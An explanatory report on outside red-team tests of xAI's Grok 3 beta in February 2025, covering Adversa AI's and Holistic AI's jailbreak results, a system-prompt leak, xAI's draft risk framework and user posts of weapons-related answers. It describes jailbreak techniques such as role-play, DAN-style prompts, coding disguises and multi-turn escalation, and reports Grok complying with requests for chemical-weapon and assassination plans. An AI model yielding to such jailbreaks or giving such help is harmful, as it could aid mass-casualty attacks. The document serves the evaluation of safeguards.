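# Outside Red-Teaming Reports on Grok 3 Beta's Safeguards, February 2025

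## What xAI released in February 2025 and what it had said about safety

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 3, a large language model (the kind of AI system that runs a chatbot), as a beta on 17 February 2025. By the next day, the security firm Adversa AI had reported in *Grok 3 Jailbreak and AI red Teaming* (2025) that the model's safeguards were very weak. xAI had published no model card for Grok 3, so nobody outside the company could check that finding against xAI's own safety tests.

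### The terms

To explain the vocabulary with a harmless example, suppose a public library runs a chatbot that recommends detective novels and must never reveal who did it. Its *safeguards* are whatever the library uses to keep the secret, such as training the model to withhold endings, filtering out any reply that contains the murderer's name, or giving the model a written instruction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines the word more broadly, as any protective measure meant to keep an AI system from causing harm. If a reader asks for the ending and the chatbot declines, that reply is a *refusal*. A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to get the answer anyway, such as a request for a book-club quiz with the answers filled in. The librarians are *red-teaming* the chatbot if they try to get endings out of it before readers can.

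The written instruction is part of the *system prompt*, the text that a developer places before every conversation. A developer can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model. Grok 3's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that called Musk and President Trump spreaders of misinformation. VentureBeat reported the resulting criticism in *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*.

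A *model card*, or system card, is a developer's published account of a model and its safety tests. The library's card might list which novels the chatbot knows and how many of 200 attempts got it to reveal an ending. Leading laboratories usually publish a card with each major model. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) described the cards as a way for researchers and policymakers to judge a model's abilities and dangers.

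MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, treats refusing plain harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks as related but separate properties in its *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), because two systems can do equally well on plain requests and very differently when someone tries to get around their safeguards. This distinction matters for Grok because part of the older evidence against it concerns undisguised requests.

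### The launch

xAI presented the model in a livestream late on Monday 17 February. It was really a family of four models, according to *Grok 3 Scales Up*: a full-size and a smaller one, each in a version that reasons before answering and a version that does not. Users switched the reasoning on with a button marked Think. In this Think mode the model worked through a problem for anything from a few seconds to several minutes, and the user could read the reasoning as well as the answer. (That gave the safeguards two texts to cover, since harmful detail does as much damage in the reasoning as in the reply.)

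xAI openly presented Grok 3 as unfinished. Its launch post of 19 February, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), described the models as "still in training" and said frequent updates would follow over the coming months. Musk told livestream viewers to "expect some imperfections at first" and promised improvements almost every day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk's xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025). Axios's *Elon Musk unveils Grok 3 chatbot* quoted him as saying that anyone who wanted a more polished product should "perhaps wait a week". These statements were not about safeguards in particular, but such frequent changes mean that tests run on 18 February and 25 February may have examined rather different products under the same name.

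Access to Grok 3 was limited at first but expanded quickly. The technology site Thurrott reported that only subscribers to X Premium+, the top paid tier of Musk's social network, would get Grok 3 at launch, with some features reserved for a new $30-a-month plan called SuperGrok. ETCentric's *xAI Launches Grok 3 as Standalone and for X Premium+ Subs* (2025) reported that SuperGrok subscribers could also use the model, without the social network's features. In its own post, xAI also listed the cheaper Premium tier and announced that it was extending Grok 3 to all Grok users, with usage limits. The "beta" label is therefore a poor indication of how many people could use the model that week.

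The launch post has one sentence on safety. xAI wrote that, after releasing its risk framework the week before, it was "particularly interested" in progress on human oversight of AI and on robustness to attack during training. The post's main comparison table covers eight benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics, science, coding and factual recall, but none tests whether Grok 3 declines harmful requests. In *Grok Grok*, published in late February, AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz complained that there was still no model card and that outsiders were "totally in the dark" on safety.

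xAI knew what a model card was. It had published a short one for its first model in November 2023, and xAI's *Model card* for Grok-1 has a line on adversarial testing with early users, though no results. The blog AI Lab Watch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, overlooked that page when it called the card that came out in August 2025 the company's first; that one, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), covers a later model. A missing card does not prove that xAI skipped the tests. When Nolan asked about Grok 4 in July 2025, that model had no card either, and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, insisted that the company had tested it for dangerous capabilities, without giving the results. For an outsider the two situations look the same.

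### Testing through a chat window

Grok 3 also launched without an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send prompts to a model and receive its replies. xAI promised one "in the coming weeks". The delay considerably affected the first outside tests.

With an API, a tester can send thousands of prompts from a script in an afternoon and repeat each one many times, which matters because a language model may refuse a request once and grant it on the next try. The tester can often also choose the system prompt and a fixed version of the model. In a chat window, someone has to enter the prompts more or less by hand, within the usage limits, under a system prompt that the developer controls and may change between attempts. Holistic AI said in its *Grok-3 Red Teaming & Jailbreaking Audit* (2025) that it limited its first audit to jailbreak tests in Think mode because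 Grok 3 had no API. It tested Grok 3 on 37 prompts, whereas its results for two rival reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, cover 237.

The public used Grok 3 through the chat window, with whatever filters and instructions xAI had added to the model, so a failure there is a failure of the actual product. However, a tester cannot tell from the chat window which layer failed, or how often it would fail over a thousand tries.

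### The draft framework of 10 February

A week before the launch, xAI published an eight-page draft Risk Management Framework on how it proposed to deal with malicious use of its models and loss of control over them. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, xAI and fifteen other companies had each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that the commitments were voluntary, but they were fairly specific. The UK government announced that the companies would define which levels of severe risk they considered intolerable and what they would do to stay below them.

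On malicious use, xAI acknowledged that without safeguards, advanced models could make it easier to develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons. The draft focuses on requests that carry a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of more than a hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. Grok would apply "heightened safeguards" to these requests. xAI made an exception for vetted users such as outside safety auditors, and ten days later xAI (2025) added another for information that is already easy to find.

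xAI's promises vary a good deal in firmness. It wrote in the present tense that it trains Grok to "robustly refuse" requests for help with highly injurious misuse. It listed filters among the measures it "may potentially utilize". These would be classifiers, programs that check whether a user's prompt or the model's reply is safe when the subject is weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. The same list includes refusal training and "circuit breakers", a technique that interrupts the internal activity behind a hazardous output. xAI also stated an intention to build in adequate safeguards before releasing Grok for "general availability", and said it "will" have both internal and qualified external red teams attack those safeguards. The outside testers had no published results from such red-teaming of Grok 3 to compare with their own.

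xAI proposed to judge whether its safeguards were adequate by using a set of benchmarks, with a threshold for each. In the draft, every threshold is written as "X%", with an example figure in brackets.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Example threshold | Comparison score in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology laboratory skills | 15% | 22.1% for expert virologists, 35.4% for the best language models |
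| WMDP-Bio | Knowledge related to biological hazards | 65% | 82.2% for GPT-4 |
| LAB-Bench ProtocolQA | Repairing altered laboratory protocols | 50% | 79% for human experts |
| BioLP-bench | Finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol | 20% | 38.4% for the average expert |
| Cybench | Professional-level hacking challenges | 30% | 35% for the leading model of 2024 |
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge related to cyberattacks | 50% | 55.3% for GPT-4 |

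xAI put off the real numbers to a later version, which it planned to release within three months. Blanks in a draft would be forgivable if so much did not hang on them. Safeguards, xAI wrote, are "adequate only if" Grok's performance falls within the stated thresholds, and with no thresholds stated, the promise of adequate safeguards had no content that anyone could test. The company also kept a way out, since it thought that the benefits of a release might in some cases outweigh the risks on a particular benchmark.

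Lower scores are safer on these benchmarks, and four of the six example figures are below scores that existing models had already reached. Either xAI meant to sell models that knew less about these subjects than GPT-4, which is hard to believe of a company advertising its most capable system, or it meant scores measured with refusals and filters in place. AI Lab Watch found the draft ambiguous but leaned towards the second reading. All six benchmarks put questions and tasks to the model directly, without jailbreaks, so even a completed table would not have shown how Grok behaves when someone tries to trick it, which only xAI's promise of red-teaming covered.

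The draft framework's scope is a larger gap. xAI expected the framework to apply to future models "not currently in development", and used the name Grok throughout as shorthand for those models. Grok 3 was in development on 10 February, since xAI still described it as in training nine days later. By its wording, the draft therefore excluded the model xAI was about to release. Even the sentence about training Grok to refuse, although it is in the present tense, is not about Grok 3.

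The draft could be read more loosely as covering Grok 3, since xAI gave "future versions of Grok" as an example of what it covered and mentioned the framework alongside Grok 3's further training in the launch post. But xAI had expressed only an interest in robustness, which is far from a commitment to test for it, and a beta arguably falls short of "general availability". It would therefore be hard to show that xAI broke its draft with Grok 3. The draft is better evidence that, a week before the launch, xAI itself thought a responsible release called for working safeguards and for red teams to attack them.

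### Grok's earlier record

Grok was known for being permissive before Grok 3, and xAI had encouraged that reputation. xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) advertised a chatbot with "a rebellious streak" that would answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject. The same post ends with a pledge to work towards reliable safeguards against catastrophic misuse. These aims are compatible, since a chatbot can tell rude jokes and still refuse to help with a weapon, but xAI did not explain how it would distinguish spicy questions from dangerous ones.

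Adversa AI, which sells red-teaming services, compared Grok with six other chatbots in April 2024. Its *LLM Red Teaming* (2024) used four jailbreaks: role-play, a request disguised as a programming task, a computed string of text that confuses the model, and a combination of methods. The computed string, which was already well known, failed against all seven chatbots. The other three jailbreaks all worked on Grok and Mistral's Le Chat, which tied for last place. Two worked on OpenAI's ChatGPT, and one each on Anthropic's Claude, Microsoft's Bing and Google's Gemini, though a second partly worked on Gemini. None worked on Meta's Llama.

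The ranking is weak evidence because it rests on four prompts, with only one separating Grok from ChatGPT. Adversa AI itself warned that this was "not a comprehensive comparison". The jailbreak scores also leave out a more telling failure. Grok gave information on making a bomb without a jailbreak, and seems to have answered a question about an illegal drug just as readily, so to test a jailbreak, the testers had to find a worse request that Grok would refuse. Ten months later, the day after xAI's livestream, Adversa AI published results from much the same experiment on Grok 3.

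## Tests by two security firms, Adversa AI and Holistic AI

### Adversa AI's test of 18 February

Adversa AI described its Grok 3 test as a rerun of a "very simple" experiment. The test used three classes of attack from the firm's 2024 comparison: linguistic attacks such as role-play, programming attacks that disguise the request as a coding task, and adversarial attacks that replace telltale words with text that looks different but that the model processes in nearly the same way.

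The testers asked for help with making a bomb, extracting the illegal drug DMT and getting rid of a dead body. They began with a known role-play jailbreak, which worked. The programming and adversarial attacks also worked. The firm concluded that "every jailbreak approach and every risk was successful", though it cautioned that the assessment was "not an exhaustive ranking".

The report came out the day after the livestream, so the testers must have used Grok 3 more or less as xAI first released it. Most of the report is screenshots, and the firm did not say how many times it tried each attack or what it counted as a success.

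Those two details can greatly change a result. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three openly downloadable models. Attacks in less widely used languages succeeded 96% of the time when a program graded the replies by keywords, but only 2.7% of the time when a language model graded them under stricter instructions. Changing just the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two other attacks. Adversa AI's testers were struck by how much detail Grok 3 gave, so they probably weren't seeing replies that complied without providing anything useful. But they gave no success rate and reported only that each attack worked at least once.

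### The prompt leak

Adversa AI also got Grok 3 to reveal its full system prompt. The model refused a plain request but complied after what the firm called "advanced tricks". Alex Polyakov, the firm's chief executive, considered this worse than the jailbreaks. He told Futurism that a leaked prompt gives attackers "the blueprint of how the model thinks", as Tangermann reported in *Researchers Find Elon Musk’s New Grok AI Is Extremely Vulnerable to Hacking*.

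That is an exaggeration. A system prompt shows a reader which rules to work around but very little about what the model learned in training. Grok's prompt was not much of a secret either. Within a week of the launch, users on X were quoting its instruction about Musk and Trump, according to Fortune (2025). By July 2025 xAI was editing Grok's prompts in public files, several of which the programmer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, although one version of Grok 4 still refused to reveal its prompt. The leak is better evidence for the narrower claim that Grok 3 could not reliably stick to a refusal it had just given.

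Polyakov also warned about AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. He argued that an attacker could hide a jailbreak in an email and take over an agent that answers messages automatically. For Grok 3, he was describing a future risk, because the model had no API and outside developers could not yet build agents on it.

### The table of 4 February

Press reports compared Grok 3 with rivals that Adversa AI had tested two weeks earlier. The firm's *AI Red Teaming Reasoning LLM US vs China* (2025) covered seven models and four attacks, one from each of the three classes and one that combined methods. The harmful requests were for help making a bomb, extracting DMT, breaking into a government database and stealing a car.

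| Model | Developer | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | OpenAI | 0 of 4 |
| o3-mini | OpenAI | 0 of 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0 of 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | Alibaba | 3 of 4 |
| Gemini Flash 2 Thinking | Google | 4 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 4 of 4 |
| Kimi 1.5 | Moonshot AI | 4 of 4 |

The article's text and table disagree. According to the text, the programming attack worked on two of the seven models and the adversarial attack on four, but the table lists four and three. The table is probably closer to the truth on the programming attack, because the text names only DeepSeek and Qwen as vulnerable, but the article later shows Gemini complying after two requests. This also means that the firm gave at least one model a second try. The article doesn't show which adversarial count is correct. If the text is correct, one of the models did worse than its score in the table.

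Accounts of Grok 3 itself conflict in a similar way. Tangermann reported that three of the four techniques had worked on it. Adversa AI described only three techniques in its own report and said that all of them had worked. Neither account explains the difference. On the scale of the February table, three out of four would put Grok 3 level with Qwen, and success with every technique would put it level with DeepSeek R1.

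That is weak evidence, because four attacks are too few to distinguish models with similar safeguards. A model that gave way to half of all attacks would still block four in a row one time in sixteen. The gap between none and four is some evidence that the models differ, but a gap of one attack is too small to count.

Polyakov told Futurism that Grok 3's safety was "on par with Chinese LLMs, not Western-grade security", but his own firm's table does not support that division between Chinese and Western models. Google's model failed all four attacks and did worse than Alibaba's, and in the firm's 2024 comparison a French chatbot tied with Grok for last place. Adversa AI noted that the Gemini model was still in development and not yet in Google's public app, which is a fair excuse for Google. Still, it would be more accurate to say that Grok 3 did much worse than the table's three models from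 OpenAI and Anthropic, and about as badly as everyone else's.

### Were Grok's answers more dangerous?

In an email quoted in ZDNET's *Yikes* (2025), Polyakov said that Grok, and occasionally DeepSeek, gave "executable" instructions, whereas a jailbroken model from OpenAI or Anthropic typically gives a vague outline with the details "watered down". If he was right, this difference matters more than the number of attacks that worked, since a few complete answers may do more harm than many vague ones.

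Adversa AI published little to back the comparison. None of its attacks of 4 February had worked on the OpenAI and Anthropic models, so that test produced no jailbroken answers from them to compare with Grok's. Polyakov must have had other answers in mind, perhaps from the older models in the 2024 comparison. In the same February article, Adversa AI had also described DeepSeek's answer about DMT as the most detailed it had seen from any model.

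To check the claim, someone would have to give the same requests to several jailbroken models and have chemists and explosives specialists grade the answers without knowing which model produced each one. The graders would need a list of what a working answer must contain. They would have to judge whether the steps are correct as well as specific, because a language model can produce a long, confidently worded recipe that fails. They should also compare each answer with what a person could find by ordinary searching, to measure the model's *uplift*, the help it gives beyond other available sources.

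Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) did part of this checking in *AI Security Leaderboard*, for the non-profit research group FAR.AI. They listed harmful content for each request and scored every reply against the list. The people who checked the scoring were experienced red-teamers, not weapons specialists, so they judged whether an answer was specific enough for an expert to assess, not whether it was correct. Nobody appears to have done even this partial check for Grok 3, and Polyakov's claim remains an informed impression.

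### Holistic AI's audit of 25 February

Holistic AI, a London firm, tested Grok 3 a little more systematically. It used 37 jailbreak prompts from its own collection and from published security research, including well-known role-play prompts such as "Do Anything Now" (DAN). A language model classified the replies as safe or unsafe, and human reviewers checked the classifications. Grok 3 blocked one of the 37 attempts.

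| Model | Attempts blocked | Jailbreak resistance | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 37 of 37 | 100% | 90% to 100% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 12 of 37 | 32% | 18% to 50% |
| Grok 3 | 1 of 37 | 2.7% | 0.1% to 14% |

Holistic AI published counts and percentages without confidence intervals, but readers can calculate the intervals from the counts. Suppose that a model blocks a share *p* of all attacks of some kind, and that the testers draw 37 of those attacks at random. The chance that the model blocks all 37 is *p*³⁷. This is 2.5% when *p* = 0.905, so a model with a true resistance below about 90% would very rarely get o1's perfect score. For Grok 3, the upper limit comes from the chance of blocking at most one attack, which is (1 − *p*)³⁷ + 37*p*(1 − *p*)³⁶. That chance falls to 2.5% when *p* reaches about 14%, so a model with a true resistance above that level would be unlikely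 to block as few attacks as Grok 3 did.

The three intervals do not overlap, so chance alone would be a poor explanation of the ranking. But this assumes a random sample of attacks, and neither firm drew one. Holistic AI chose its prompts, and several of those it named ask the model to play a character who has no rules. In the library chatbot example, a tester who tries 37 wordings of the book-club quiz has tested one trick 37 times. If Holistic AI's prompts resemble each other in this way, they provide less information than 37 independent attacks would, and the intervals are too narrow.

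A random sample also needs a defined pool to draw from. Timm and colleagues built theirs from 67 techniques that could be combined into more than a hundred million attacks, then drew 1,000 at random. Their intervals therefore describe how a model fares against that pool, while Holistic AI's percentages describe only 37 particular prompts. The choice of attacks matters a lot. DeepSeek R1 blocked 32% of Holistic AI's attempts, but none in a test by Cisco and university researchers that Lazzaro (2025) mentioned in *Anthropic’s Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most secure model yet*.

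Well-known prompts also bias results, because developers can read them too. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, notes that developers have programmed systems to stop DAN attacks, although role-play can still succeed in combination with other methods. In its test of 4 February, Adversa AI used a less popular related prompt instead of DAN, in case developers had added DAN to their training data. The security company Gray Swan keeps its test prompts private so that they stay out of training data, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. OpenAI may have trained o1 against the famous prompts, and o1's perfect score on them probably overstates how well it would resist new ones.

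The same bias makes Grok 3's result look worse. Many of Holistic AI's prompts had been public for a long time, so they were among the easiest for xAI to prepare for, yet 36 of the 37 still worked. The success rate for attacks in general may be different, but xAI had evidently not blocked the publicly available ones.

Holistic AI did not list what the prompts asked for, so the 2.7% cannot be treated as a figure about weapons. It also did not say whether it had reached o1 and R1 through their apps or their APIs, and a difference in system prompts could account for some of the gap. It gave no date for the test, which could have run before or after the patches xAI made to Grok 3 that week.

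Both firms sell this kind of testing, and both reports end by inviting the reader to a product demonstration, so the firms had a commercial reason to publish alarming results about a famous new model. That is more a reason to want their prompts and transcripts than to disbelieve them, and Holistic AI, at least, was willing to publish a perfect score for o1.

### The missing half of the audit

Holistic AI's full audit has a second part, with 200 further prompts on sensitive topics. According to Lazzaro, the answers counted as unsafe in this part included pseudoscientific health advice, biased hiring recommendations and tips on risky investments without a warning. The firm marked Grok 3's results for this part "TBA" and promised to publish them when the API opened. In early March it told Lazzaro that it still could not run enough prompts without an API. It does not appear to have published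 the results since.

The gap matters, as the figures for the other two models show. Over all 237 prompts, o1 gave 5 unsafe answers and R1 gave 27, but R1 had failed 25 of the 37 jailbreaks and o1 had failed none. If the totals include the jailbreaks, as seems likely from the numbers, R1 gave only 2 unsafe answers to the other 200 prompts, against 5 for o1. In that case, R1 was about as safe as o1 when nobody was trying to trick it, despite doing badly against jailbreaks. Grok 3 might have shown the same pattern or might have done badly on both kinds of prompt, and its score of 1 out of 37 on the jailbreaks doesn't show which.

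### Later tests of Grok and its rivals

Later tests can help show whether Grok 3's weakness was a temporary fault of an unfinished beta, though they cannot show how it behaved in February 2025. Lazzaro reported that in March 2025 Holistic AI ran its full audit on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which blocked all 37 jailbreaks and gave no unsafe answers to the other 200 prompts.

Grok 4 did hardly better than Grok 3 when Holistic AI tested it through the API that July. *Proactive AI Governance Could’ve Helped the Grok 4 Launch* reports that 90% of jailbreak attempts succeeded, and that 11% of answers to ordinary harmful requests and 15% of answers to openly malicious ones were unsafe. Holistic AI says each set had 100 prompts, but SiliconANGLE's *Holistic AI report* (2025) gives 100 as the total for all three. If there were 100 jailbreak prompts, the exact confidence interval for Grok 4's resistance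 runs from about 5% to 18%. This overlaps with Grok 3's interval, so the rise from 2.7% to 10% does not prove that Grok 4 is more resistant.

Results that month from a rival firm, SplxAI, suggest that a model's set-up matters a great deal. SplxAI found Grok 4 very easy to jailbreak with no system prompt, but with a basic one the model scored 90.74% on security and 98.81% on safety. CyberScoop reported that the firm used more than 1,000 attack scenarios.

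The tests of 2026 mostly place Grok among the weaker of the leading models:

- In spring 2026 US government auditors got workable information for attacks out of Grok, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, after getting past safeguards on each. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* lists the four only as Platforms A to D, so nobody can tell which result was Grok's.
- Cisco found that 34.2% of single-message attacks worked on Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning switched off, and 88.3% of attacks spread over a longer conversation. SiliconANGLE (2026) gave the corresponding figures as 18.1% and 73.4% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and 2.7% and 24.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.
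- In July, Timm and colleagues looked for jailbreaks that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or hacking. Among 1,000 random attacks they found 63 for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) put the cost of finding one at $58 for Grok, and at more than $14,000 for the two models that held.
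- The security firm Mindgard got Grok to produce sexual and violent images with a jailbreak that had also worked on ChatGPT. Grok repeatedly refused when reporters tried the same prompt, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*.

Grok 4.5 did better than Grok 4.3 only in biology. Timm and colleagues found ten such jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3, with an expert choosing the attacks, and none in Grok 4.5. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reported that a later outside test by LatchBio ranked Grok 4.6 as the strongest model at refusing disguised hazardous biology tasks while still completing routine work. Later in September the company released Grok 4.7 with what Deutscher's *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (2026) called safety upgrades, so the July figures are for an older model.

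## Users' public reports of weapons-related answers

The public evidence that Grok 3 would help with chemical weapons comes mainly from users, who posted their conversations with the model on X about a week after the launch. Adversa AI asked it about a bomb, a drug and a dead body, and Holistic AI did not list its requests.

### Linus Ekenstam's posts

The best-known reports came from Linus Ekenstam, co-founder of the sales software Flocurve and a self-described "AI evangelist". He wrote that Grok was giving him "hundreds of pages of detailed instructions" on making chemical weapons of mass destruction. The Daily Dot (2025) reported that he also claimed to have a full list of suppliers and instructions for getting the materials. VentureBeat quoted his claim that the compound could "kill millions of people".

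Ekenstam sensibly showed much less than this in public. Werner's jokey blog post, *Elon’s Grok 3 now builds chemical weapons for you…*, described a redacted screenshot in which Grok gave Ekenstam ingredients and steps for making an unnamed "toxin" in his "bunker lab". The screenshot showed that Grok had gone along with the request. The press accounts rely on Ekenstam's word for the hundreds of pages, the suppliers and the possible deaths. The figure of millions of deaths is the weakest claim, because the number of people a poison could kill depends on how much someone can make and spread, as well as on how toxic it is.

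None of these accounts includes the wording of Ekenstam's requests. The phrase "bunker lab" may come from a scenario he had set up for the model, but it could equally have come from Grok.

On 24 February Ekenstam posted that he had asked Grok to assassinate Musk. He wrote that Grok had produced several plans "with high success potential", and that its plans against other prominent people also disturbed him. He attached an image, but the chance of success was only an opinion. In its draft framework of 20 February, xAI promised heightened safeguards for requests that risked large-scale violence, terrorism or the use of weapons of mass destruction. Those safeguards would clearly apply to the chemical weapon case, but they may not apply to a plan to kill one person unless it counts as terrorism. A model could therefore have complied fully with the draft and still written some of the plans Ekenstam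 described.

In a video, Ekenstam said that he and about nine other people had been trying to reach xAI to get it to take some things down or "just turn it off", at least temporarily. He argued that anyone who releases a model takes on "enormous responsibility", however truth-seeking the model is supposed to be. He later reported that xAI had added guardrails, but that he could still partly get around them.

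### Other users' reports

The Daily Dot collected several more cases from the same period.

| Subject | What the user made public | How the user got the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal drugs, then a nerve agent and a supposedly new chemical weapon | A link to the conversation, posted on the weekend of 22 and 23 February | One long conversation; no jailbreak mentioned |
| Incendiary weapons | A post about the result | A jailbreak, which The Daily Dot called easy |
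| 3D-printed firearms | Posts by several users | Not stated, though the description suggests plain requests |

The drugs conversation is the best documented of these because the user shared a link to it, which is harder to crop or forge than a screenshot. The user, ClarkMcDo, complained that xAI had ignored earlier messages and wanted the post to trend until the company took notice. By this user's account, Grok first covered how to get away with dealing drugs, then how to make them, and only later chemical weapons. A gradual approach like this can work as a jailbreak even if no single message looks like one. When Cisco later tested Grok 4.1 Fast, attacks spread over a conversation succeeded far more often than single-message attacks.

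The supposedly new weapon is the weakest evidence of danger in the list, although it sounds the most alarming. A language model can invent a substance's name and properties in seconds, and only laboratory work could show whether the substance can exist or would harm anyone. The user with the easy jailbreak also got a "prototype" for a missile-defence system for her home. That system presumably would not stop a missile, and a confident answer about a weapon may be just as impractical.

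The Daily Dot also mentioned that in January 2025 X users had found that Grok would explain how to make homemade explosives and give shopping links for the materials. Those reports are about an earlier model, so they are not evidence about Grok 3. They fit Adversa AI's April 2024 finding that Grok gave information on bombs without a jailbreak, and suggest that xAI had not fixed that weakness nine months later.

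Whether a user needed a jailbreak matters because the two cases point to different faults. If Grok answers a plain request for weapon instructions, then either xAI never trained it to refuse such requests or the training did not work, and the company could find the fault by testing a list of direct requests. If the answer takes a jailbreak, the model has learned to refuse but can be made to comply, and finding out how takes testers who think like attackers. Because half of Holistic AI's audit is missing, the users' posts are some of the only public evidence of how Grok 3 handled plain requests, but most of them omit the wording of the prompts.

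### Mowshowitz's assessment

In late February, Zvi Mowshowitz, the newsletter writer who had complained about the missing model card, called Grok 3 "trivial to jailbreak". In one of his examples, a taunt overcame a refusal. In another, Grok gave details about making nuclear weapons in a reply that treated the user as Musk. If he was right, the distinction between plain requests and jailbreaks hardly mattered in practice for Grok 3, because users could easily get past its refusals.

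Mowshowitz had been using Grok 3 as his main model, but he took many of his examples from other people's posts on X, so his verdict should not count as independent confirmation of the users' reports. His verdict agrees with Holistic AI's result.

Mowshowitz also found some comfort in Grok 3 being a closed model. xAI ran it on its own servers, so the company could change the filters or the system prompt for everyone at once, or withdraw the model in an emergency. Ekenstam's appeal to turn Grok off depended on xAI having this control. A developer can't do the same with a model people have downloaded, because the copies stay on their machines. Mowshowitz thought that keeping the weaknesses obscure could work for a time, and hoped that nobody would do real damage before xAI fixed them.

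This is a real but limited advantage. A patch does not delete answers users already saved, and xAI could patch only the failures it knew about. Ekenstam and ClarkMcDo publicised the failures they found to get them fixed, but someone who wanted a weapon would have kept quiet about them.

### How much a transcript can prove

A single authentic transcript of Grok giving a user instructions for a chemical weapon would show that xAI's safeguards did not reliably prevent such answers, even if Grok refused in many other cases.

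Posted transcripts are weak evidence of how often the failure happens, because people rarely post refusals. If 50,000 users asked for something dangerous and Grok refused 99.9% of them, 50 users would have alarming screenshots. The same number would have them if 100 users asked and Grok refused half, so posts on X would look much the same in both cases. Telling the two cases apart requires counting attempts as well as successes, as Holistic AI did.

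A transcript also cannot show that the instructions would work. No chemist or weapons specialist appears to have published a check of the February 2025 answers. Ekenstam's redactions were responsible but prevented the public from checking the answers. He or xAI could still have shown the full text privately to a specialist, who could have started by reading the steps for errors and omissions, without making anything.

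Later evidence makes it less likely that the February posts were, in general, staged by people looking for attention. In August 2025, Forbes (2025) used Google searches to find shared Grok conversations, including some with instructions for making drugs and bombs and one with a plan to assassinate Musk. Users had created these pages by pressing a share button, and one user, whose conversation was harmless, told Forbes he had not known this would make it searchable. The conversations cannot confirm what Ekenstam saw, but they show that Grok gave similar answers to people who, as far as anyone knows, were not campaigning against xAI.

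### The dispute over uplift

Mowshowitz described many people who either welcomed Grok's openness about chemical weapons or dismissed concerns about it because they thought the knowledge would spread anyway. A related and more serious argument is that the information is already public, so a chatbot gives an attacker no additional help by repeating it. xAI accepted a version of this argument by exempting easy-to-find information in its draft framework.

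Critics answer that gathering scattered information, putting it in order and solving problems along the way is itself help. A beginner rebuilding a car engine will get further with a patient mechanic on the phone than with a shelf of manuals, even if the manuals contain everything needed. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, set out both sides in an article on AI and toxins. Chatbots do not supply controlled materials or hands-on practice, but they can help users, especially those with some relevant background, turn open information into an ordered plan and check whether it is feasible.

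Experts discussed a later version of Grok in January 2026, after the British radio station LBC tested it, as Henrys reported in *Grok instructs users how to make chemical weapons*. Grok gave LBC instructions for making several chemical agents and a toxin, and information about a biological weapon. It identified some details as restricted and tried to change the subject, but LBC got past this in under five minutes. LBC could not get the same results from other popular chatbots. This time specialists reviewed some of the output and confirmed that the guidance on the toxin could cause serious harm. That harm included accidental poisoning of the would-be user, so they did not quite confirm that the instructions worked.

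Lennie Phillips, a research fellow at the British defence think tank RUSI who had investigated chemical attacks in Syria, was the more worried. He said that Grok takes away "the mystery of lab work" and opens the possibility to people who had thought they needed special facilities. In his view it "widens the pool of potential users" of chemical agents and makes them less likely to be caught. James Milnes, a former specialist in such weapons at the Ministry of Defence and NATO, replied in effect that most of the knowledge had been available for years. He saw the main limits as intent, access to materials and practical competence. AI "can speed up learning", he said, but does not replace real capability. (RUSI's *Grok instructs users how to make chemical weapons* repeats Phillips's remarks without Milnes's.)

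Phillips and Milnes disagree less than they seem to, because Phillips was talking mostly about who would try and Milnes about who would succeed. As a hypothetical example, suppose ten capable people each have a 20% chance of making a chemical agent without being caught, which gives two expected successes. If a chatbot then encourages 30 novices to try, each with a 1% chance, attempts quadruple but expected successes rise only from 2 to 2.3, much as Milnes would predict. If the chatbot's advice on avoiding detection also raises the capable group's chance to 30%, the total becomes 3.3.

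By these numbers, most of the added danger comes from the advice on not getting caught, which Milnes's point about old knowledge and practical skill does not really address. ClarkMcDo's February 2025 conversation included similar advice on avoiding the police, though it concerned drugs.

Alexander Ghionis, who studies AI and chemical weapons at the University of Sussex, told LBC that a fluent, confident description can raise "perceived feasibility much faster than real feasibility". This might lead more people to try and fail, and some of them could still hurt themselves or others. The same effect is a reason to be careful with Ekenstam's reports, because a user without training in chemistry could overestimate the answers.

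These remarks all concern a model released after Grok 3, so they can clarify the argument about the February answers but cannot show how useful those answers were.

### The OECD monitor's entry

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs an online monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on Grok 3, *Grok 3 AI Sparks Chemical Weapons and Censorship Controversy*, is labelled "AI incident" and lists death and injury among the types of harm. The entry is not official confirmation that the model caused harm, because it carries a notice that the information does not represent the official views of the OECD or its member countries, and its summary and explanation are marked as AI-generated.

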